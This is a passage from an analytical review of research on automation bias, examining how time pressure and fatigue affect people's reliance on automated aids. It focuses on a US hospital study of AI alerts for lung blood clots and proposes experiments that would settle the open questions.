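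The evidence for this is indirect. Lyell and Coiera compared studies that differed in many ways besides how hard the advice was to check, and few of them compared errors with and without automation. The prescribing experiment doesn't support the account either, since the long scenarios required more checking but did not lead to more errors. However, they mostly gave students more drugs to check, and any single false alarm may have been only slightly harder to verify. A stronger test would keep the scenario the same and make the page that exposes the false alarm harder to find or understand.

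Lyell and Coiera concluded that reducing cognitive load might reduce automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the students who missed dangerous drugs while under a lower load, unless "load" can mean either the checking a task demands or the effort a person puts into checking. A task can demand a lot of checking even when the person doing it makes little effort to check. Making verification easier would reduce the demand, but reducing people's effort would presumably worsen the bias.

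### Screeners and drone operators against the clock

Laboratory experiments outside medicine have varied time pressure more directly, usually with short tasks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The study has a companion 2008 conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*.

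Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found a different result with luggage X-rays. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the X-ray, and time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid. In another, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure reduced performance only for those without an aid.

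Salatino and colleagues cite this work as an example of how time pressure may lead to over-reliance on automation. The results described here concern performance, but a simple calculation shows how a change in performance can imply a change in reliance, in either direction. Suppose a screener copies the aid's answer on some X-rays and gives their own on the rest, without knowing which answers are right:

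accuracy = share copied × aid's accuracy + share not copied × own accuracy

In this hypothetical example, the aid is right 95% of the time, and the screener is right 85% of the time when unhurried and 75% under time pressure. An unhurried screener who copies the aid's answer in half of cases gets 90% right. The table shows the same screener's results under time pressure.

| Share of answers copied when hurried | Accuracy when hurried | Fall from 90% |
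|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 10 points |
| 50% | 85% | 5 points |
| 75% | 90% | none |

Without the aid, the hurried screener also loses 10 points. An equal loss with the aid therefore means the screener copied it less, and no loss means the screener copied it more. Rieger and Manzey's results resemble the 25% row when the advice came before the inspection and the 75% row when it came after. This suggests less reliance in one experiment and more in the other. The reasoning is loose, because real participants can partly tell good advice from bad, and a non-significant effect of time pressure may still be a small loss. Even if participants relied on the aid less, wrong advice could still mislead them. Salatino and colleagues report that participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

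The order of advice and evidence seems to have mattered in the luggage experiments, but it probably doesn't explain the conflict with the drone experiment. Rice and colleagues describe their unhurried participants as having more time to evaluate the recommendations, so the advice presumably came before the decision period ended, and perhaps at its start. The luggage experiment most like the drone experiment is therefore the one in which advice came first, and hurried participants in that experiment seem to have relied on the advice less.

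The time needed to consult the aid doesn't explain the conflict well either. Hurried people might ignore an aid that takes several seconds to read, but a simple verdict about a target or a suitcase takes very little time to read. Reading time would matter more for a long written explanation from a language model.

A better explanation may be that the effect of a time limit depends on which part of the decision it cuts short. If people have too little time to inspect the material before they receive advice, they have only a weak answer of their own and good reason to defer. If they have already formed an answer but have too little time to reconsider it, they may keep it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites a study that fits the second case. People in that study were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when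 they had more time. This explanation still doesn't account for the difference between the drone task and the luggage task with advice first, which may come from the difficulty of the images or the way the researchers measured dependence.

Time pressure can also make people worse at deciding when to use advice, without consistently making them use it more or less. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting an automated suggestion. They made the right choice less often with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing them more of the automation's reasoning improved their choices, but time pressure still made them less accurate.

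More time may also lead people to reject correct advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also more likely to reject the AI when it was right. They chose how long to take, so doubts about the AI may have caused the delay. If extra time itself makes people more sceptical of all advice, its value depends on how often the AI is wrong.

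Among recent experiments with diagnostic AI, the pathology experiment with a countdown is the most similar to these laboratory tasks. The countdown reduced the pathologists' accuracy less when they had the AI. The luggage experiment had a similar result when the advice came after the image, although the pathologists saw the AI's estimate and the image together.

The laboratory work also leads to conflicting advice about when clinicians should see an AI's answer. Rieger and Manzey recommend showing it after people have made their own assessment, because the aid offset the effect of time pressure only in that order. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites another experiment in which hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came first. An emergency department might prefer the faster order, but it may be less safe when the AI is wrong, even if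 average accuracy is similar, because readers who see the advice first may never work out the correct answer they would need to recognize the error.

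## Night shifts, fatigue and reading volume in a hospital system using AI

Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists under a ten-second countdown, but a radiologist on a night shift may read scans for nine hours and may use the same software for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists in a large US hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists overruled the AI much less often after the first year, but the rate differed little between day and night or between more and less experienced radiologists. It is harder to tell whether the AI misled them, because nobody independently established which of its answers were right.

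### Alerts for blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, kills an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. When doctors suspect one, they order a CT scan with a dye that brightens the blood vessels, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark areas where a clot blocks the flow. In this hospital system, AI software also analysed the scans. If it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. Otherwise it displayed only a grey indicator.

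The study covers 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, read by 389 radiologists. Eight hospital sites adopted the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. Of the scans, 53,880 have both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis. On average, radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not.

The typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of the flagged scans when the alert arrived, whereas the readers in the Munich aneurysm study looked at the AI's marks before the original images. Radiologists who have started reading a scan may find it easier to reach their own answer, although some may have opened the scan without reading it yet.

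### High agreement without any influence

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude from the gap between 84% and 97% that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But most scans show no clot, which alone would produce a similar gap.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot. The AI and the radiologist each detect 93% of the clots and wrongly report one in 1% of the other scans. Suppose also that the radiologist never looks at the AI's answer and that the two make unrelated mistakes. The AI then flags 102 scans, and the radiologist finds a clot in about 87 of them (85%). Of the 898 scans without a flag, the radiologist clears about 883 (98%). The real agreement rates, counting every scan equally, were 83.7% and 98.2%. The radiologists presumably took some notice of the AI, but these rates don't show how much.

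Agreement with the AI is an even poorer measure of susceptibility. The study had no reference diagnosis, such as the opinion of an expert panel, to show whether radiologists were right to accept a flag. Missed clots are harder still to detect. Neither the AI nor the radiologist found a clot in about 88% of the scans, or some 47,000, and any clot a radiologist overlooked because the AI hadn't flagged it would be counted among these agreements. Such misses may be the greatest danger. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and in the Nottingham mammography study the AI did most harm by missing cancers.

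A second scan might show whether the AI or the radiologist had been right, but only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had one within 30 days. For patients whose first AI flag the radiologist had rejected, the reported percentages correspond to 26 people. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in eight of them (31%) and both found none in 17 (65%).

The eight may have had a clot that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, or developed one later. Doctors mostly order a second scan for patients who are still unwell, so missed clots are probably more common among these 26 people than among the hundreds of other patients with rejected flags. But patients who died or went to a different hospital aren't included. A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first one was clear, because clots can dissolve, especially with treatment. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both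 found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of the second scans.

### Learning, deference or different radiologists

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had not flagged.

Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have grown used to the software and stopped checking its flags carefully. The table shows an extreme version of each explanation, using invented numbers per 100 flags.

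| | Real clots | False flags | Rejected in year one | Rejected by year two | Radiologists' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 | 12 | 12 false flags and 18 real clots | 12 false flags | 18 → 0 |
| Growing deference | 70 | 30 | 30 false flags | 12 false flags | 0 → 18 |

Rejections fall from 30 to 12 in both rows, but the radiologists eliminate their errors in one row and go from no errors to 18 in the other. The actual change in errors could be anywhere between these two cases.

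Knowing how often the flags were right would narrow this down. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of similar software that found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. This product's specificity must have been higher, because at 86%, false flags alone would have appeared on more than 12% of all scans, and the software flagged only 10.7% in total. The exact figure is unknown.

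Three sites adopted the AI between July and November 2020, and the reported averages appear to give small sites as much weight as large ones. The radiologists also changed, and the average one in the AI period read these scans for only 1.7 years in total. Some of the fall may therefore come from new radiologists who trusted the AI more from the start. Tracking only those who stayed throughout would show how much individuals changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals' wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may have encouraged radiologists to go along with the AI, whether or not they believed it.

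If radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags, whether through learning or deference, they should have diagnosed clots in about two more of every 100 scans. But the monthly diagnosis rate, which ranged from 7% to 14%, showed no clear rise. An increase of that size could be too small to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation, or the AI may have started to flag different scans.

### Day and night, juniors and seniors

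None of the three comparisons in the table found a statistically significant difference in how often radiologists rejected a positive flag.

| Compared by | Positive flags rejected | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time of scan | 18.5% day, 16.3% evening, 15.4% night | 0.123 |
| Years since medical school | 16.6% (0–5), 12.8% (6–10), 14.9% (11–20), 19.4% (21 or more) | 0.502 |
| Number of lung-clot scans read | 15.9% (fewest), 14.7%, 16.6%, 16.3% (most) | 0.966 |

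Radiologists rejected slightly fewer AI flags at night than during the day, as would be expected if tired radiologists defer to the AI. A rough calculation that treats scans as independent puts the difference between almost zero and about six percentage points. A larger share of night scans came from emergency departments, but radiologists rejected emergency flags only about one percentage point less often than others, so the mix of patients explains little of the difference.

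A small fall in rejections at night could mean that tired radiologists accepted more false flags, that fewer of the night flags were false, or that a different group of radiologists works at night. The time of a scan is also a crude measure of fatigue. A radiologist who starts at 11 p.m. after a good sleep may be fresher at midnight than a colleague at the end of a day shift. Diagnoses came an average of 3.7 hours after the order, so a day radiologist may have read some of the scans taken near the end of the night.

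The result for experience resembles that of the experiment with 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, where years of experience didn't predict who gained or lost from the AI. This estimate is also quite uncertain, as 20 more years of experience could have raised the rejection rate by nearly ten percentage points or lowered it by about two. The most junior group, with zero to five years of experience, is a little odd. Training in radiology takes at least five years after medical school in the US, so these radiologists should mostly still have been trainees, yet the researchers counted them among those who signed the final reports. The researchers matched names to national registers partly with a language model, and some matches may be wrong.

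### Reading volume is not a day's workload

The p-value of 0.966 for scan volume is weak evidence that busy radiologists treat the AI the same way as others, because the 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them. At the overall flagging rate, those scans would have produced about 32 flags, fewer than one per radiologist. Their rejection rate of 15.9% could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower by chance.

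The researchers counted only scans ordered for suspected lung clots. In the AI period, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these a month, and even one at the 95th percentile read about 30, so both would have spent most of their working time on other examinations. A radiologist who read few lung-clot scans may still have had a busy day, with 100 X-rays to read, for example. The count is therefore a better measure of practice with this kind of scan, and with this AI, than of workload.

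The productivity figures have a similar problem. Radiologists read an average of 10.4 scans a month each after the AI arrived, up from 5.3 before. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have made the work more efficient, but acknowledge that changes in staffing could also explain the increase. The number of radiologists reading these scans fell from 309 to 187, although the earlier period was longer. The time from order to diagnosis hardly changed, but it includes waiting for the scan, so it doesn't show whether radiologists spent less time on each one.

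Other research also doesn't establish that AI reduces workload. *Radiologist burnout* cites a review in which about two thirds of the results on time showed that AI saved time, but pooled analyses of comparable studies found no significant effect. In a Chinese survey of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9% compared with 38.6%), and using AI while having a high workload was associated with additional risk. Another Chinese survey found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer.

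Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, a difference of about five standard errors, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe patient mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year hardly changed. The AI period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency patients, so the mortality figures don't show whether the AI or the higher reading volume harmed anyone.

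### Large differences between individuals

Radiologists increasingly differed in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Those at the 95th percentile of rejection rates rejected about 30% in year two and about 50% by year five, while the median radiologist's rate fell from about 20% to zero over the same five years or so.

Chance accounts for part of this spread. A radiologist who reads 5.4 lung-clot scans a month will see about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% probability of rejecting a flag, about 30% would reject none of their seven flags in a given year, and about 9% would reject at least three, a rate of 43% or more. Real differences probably exist too, particularly among radiologists who read hundreds of these scans, but yearly percentiles don't separate them from chance. Comparing each radiologist's rejection rate in odd and even months would show how much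 of the difference persists.

Two characteristics did have a statistically significant association with how often radiologists rejected positive flags. Women rejected 11.6% of them and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). Rejection rates also varied with how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image of the suspected clot (p = 0.029). Those who did this for about a quarter of the alerts rejected 9% of flags, while the groups who did it least and most often each rejected about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI and the most engaged found reasons to doubt it. With this many comparisons, one or two such results could arise by chance, and neither pattern shows which radiologists were correct to reject the flags they did.

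### Tired readers take longer and still miss more

The evidence that fatigue makes radiologists less accurate is better for work done without AI. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018), 12 radiologists looked for fractures in 20 bone X-rays near the end of a normal working day and again on the morning after a nine-hour night shift. The order of the two sessions varied, so practice can't easily explain the difference in accuracy.

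| | End of a normal day | After a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Fractures missed | 56 of 180 | 72 of 180 |
| False alarms | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Viewing time per case | 24.8 s | 35.9 s |
| Eye fixations per case | 65 | 105 |
| Time until first looking at the fracture | 11.1 s | 14.9 s |

After the night shift, radiologists took 45% longer over each case and still missed more fractures. They also spent less time looking at the fractures they missed than they had when rested. Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (1 for a perfect reader, 0.5 for one who guesses), fell somewhat more among the seven residents (by 0.138) than among the five senior radiologists (by 0.094), but one senior radiologist accounted for over half of the seniors' combined fall. Twelve people are too few to show that experience protects against fatigue.

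An ordinary working day has a smaller effect. In an experiment described in *Fatigue in radiology*, the average accuracy of 40 radiologists and residents searching for fractures fell from 0.885 before a day of clinical work to 0.852 after it. Tired readers don't always slow down. Hanna and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read the last five bowel scans of the day 29% faster than the first five. They suggest that a night without sleep makes people sleepy while a long day makes them impatient, or that radiologists take more care when they know they are being watched.

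Fatigue seems to particularly affect how readers search images. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search* (2017), it reduced the number of abnormalities readers correctly reported more than their false alarms. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Pershin and colleagues that found radiologists cover images less systematically as they tire. If so, a tired radiologist will be less likely to find a clot that the AI has missed. That would happen even if the radiologist ignored the AI, so it isn't necessarily automation bias.

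Hospital records show a much weaker effect than laboratory studies do. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found significantly higher rates of major discrepancies (serious disagreements between a first reading and a later review) in scans read overnight. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* gives rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. For MRI and CT scans of the blood vessels, the category that includes lung-clot scans, the rates were 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. That is an increase of about half, but only eight more discrepancies per 10,000 scans. These rates include only errors that someone later noticed.

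The review also reports that radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. But some hospitals find no increase in errors at night. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior colleagues corrected slightly fewer of the juniors' emergency reports at night than by day, though the difference could be due to chance. The juniors wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before each night shift. The lighter workload and the rest may have offset the effects of working at night.

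### Wrong cues after a night without sleep

The idea that fatigue makes clinicians defer more to diagnostic AI is an inference from two findings. Tired radiologists are less accurate, and people who have a weaker answer of their own have more reason to accept someone else's. But no published experiment seems to have given the same clinicians wrong AI output both when rested and when tired, or to have compared their responses to it on busy and quiet days.

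The nearest comparable experiment comes from the US Navy. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, had 36 trained military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor for threatening objects over about 24 hours without sleep. Like the AI in the lung-clot study, the software drew attention to suspicious places and was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted 26.8% of its wrong cues when alert, 21.2% after midnight and 23.1% the next morning. They were certainly not much more likely to accept wrong cues when tired, but the statistical test was inconclusive about whether the rate changed at all.

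Participants always did the sessions when they were tired last, so by then they had more practice at spotting the software's errors, which could have concealed an effect of fatigue. Those who first used the software in the opening session accepted 30.9% of the wrong cues, and those who first used it in the evening, after a session without it, accepted 22.7%. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction practice would produce.

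Fatigue seemed to affect participants' judgment of their own answers. Over the night, their trust in the software fell, but their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 out of five. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. If tired radiologists also become surer of their mistakes, they may have less reason to look again after accepting a false flag from the software.

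Tired people may also compensate by taking more care. In a laboratory simulation of a life-support system, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an automated aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than rested people did, and fewer of them followed it when it was wrong. But they had few competing tasks, and a radiologist with a long queue of emergency scans may not have time for more checking.

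### An experiment that would settle the question

A planned French trial comes close to what is needed, but its registered design does not include AI. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), 40 emergency radiologists will read chest CT scans, some showing lung clots, once after a night shift and once after a night's rest. The researchers will track the radiologists' eye movements and count the clots they detect.

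Adding AI would require four conditions, with each radiologist reading both unaided and with the AI, and doing so both tired and rested. The AI would need to miss some clots and falsely flag some clear scans, and an expert panel would establish the right answers. The researchers should rotate the scans so that each appears in every condition, and vary the order of the sessions. The effect of fatigue on susceptibility would then be:

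extra harm when tired = accuracy lost to wrong advice when tired − accuracy lost to wrong advice when rested

Tired radiologists might make more mistakes with the AI only because they are also less accurate without it, so the unaided readings are essential for comparison. By a rough calculation, if 40 radiologists took part, each would have to read about 15 scans on which the AI is wrong in each condition to detect an increase in the harm from 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers would have to mix these with many more scans on which the AI is right, or the radiologists would soon stop trusting it.

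Hospitals could study daily workload with records they already keep. For each scan, they would need to know how long the radiologist had been on shift and how many examinations of all kinds he or she had already read. Comparing the same radiologist early and late in a shift, and on busy and quiet days, would remove the differences between people that complicate the lung-clot study. Experts would then need to re-read a random sample of the scans without seeing the AI's result or the original report. The sample would have to include scans on which the AI and the radiologist both found nothing, because those scans would contain any clots they both missed.
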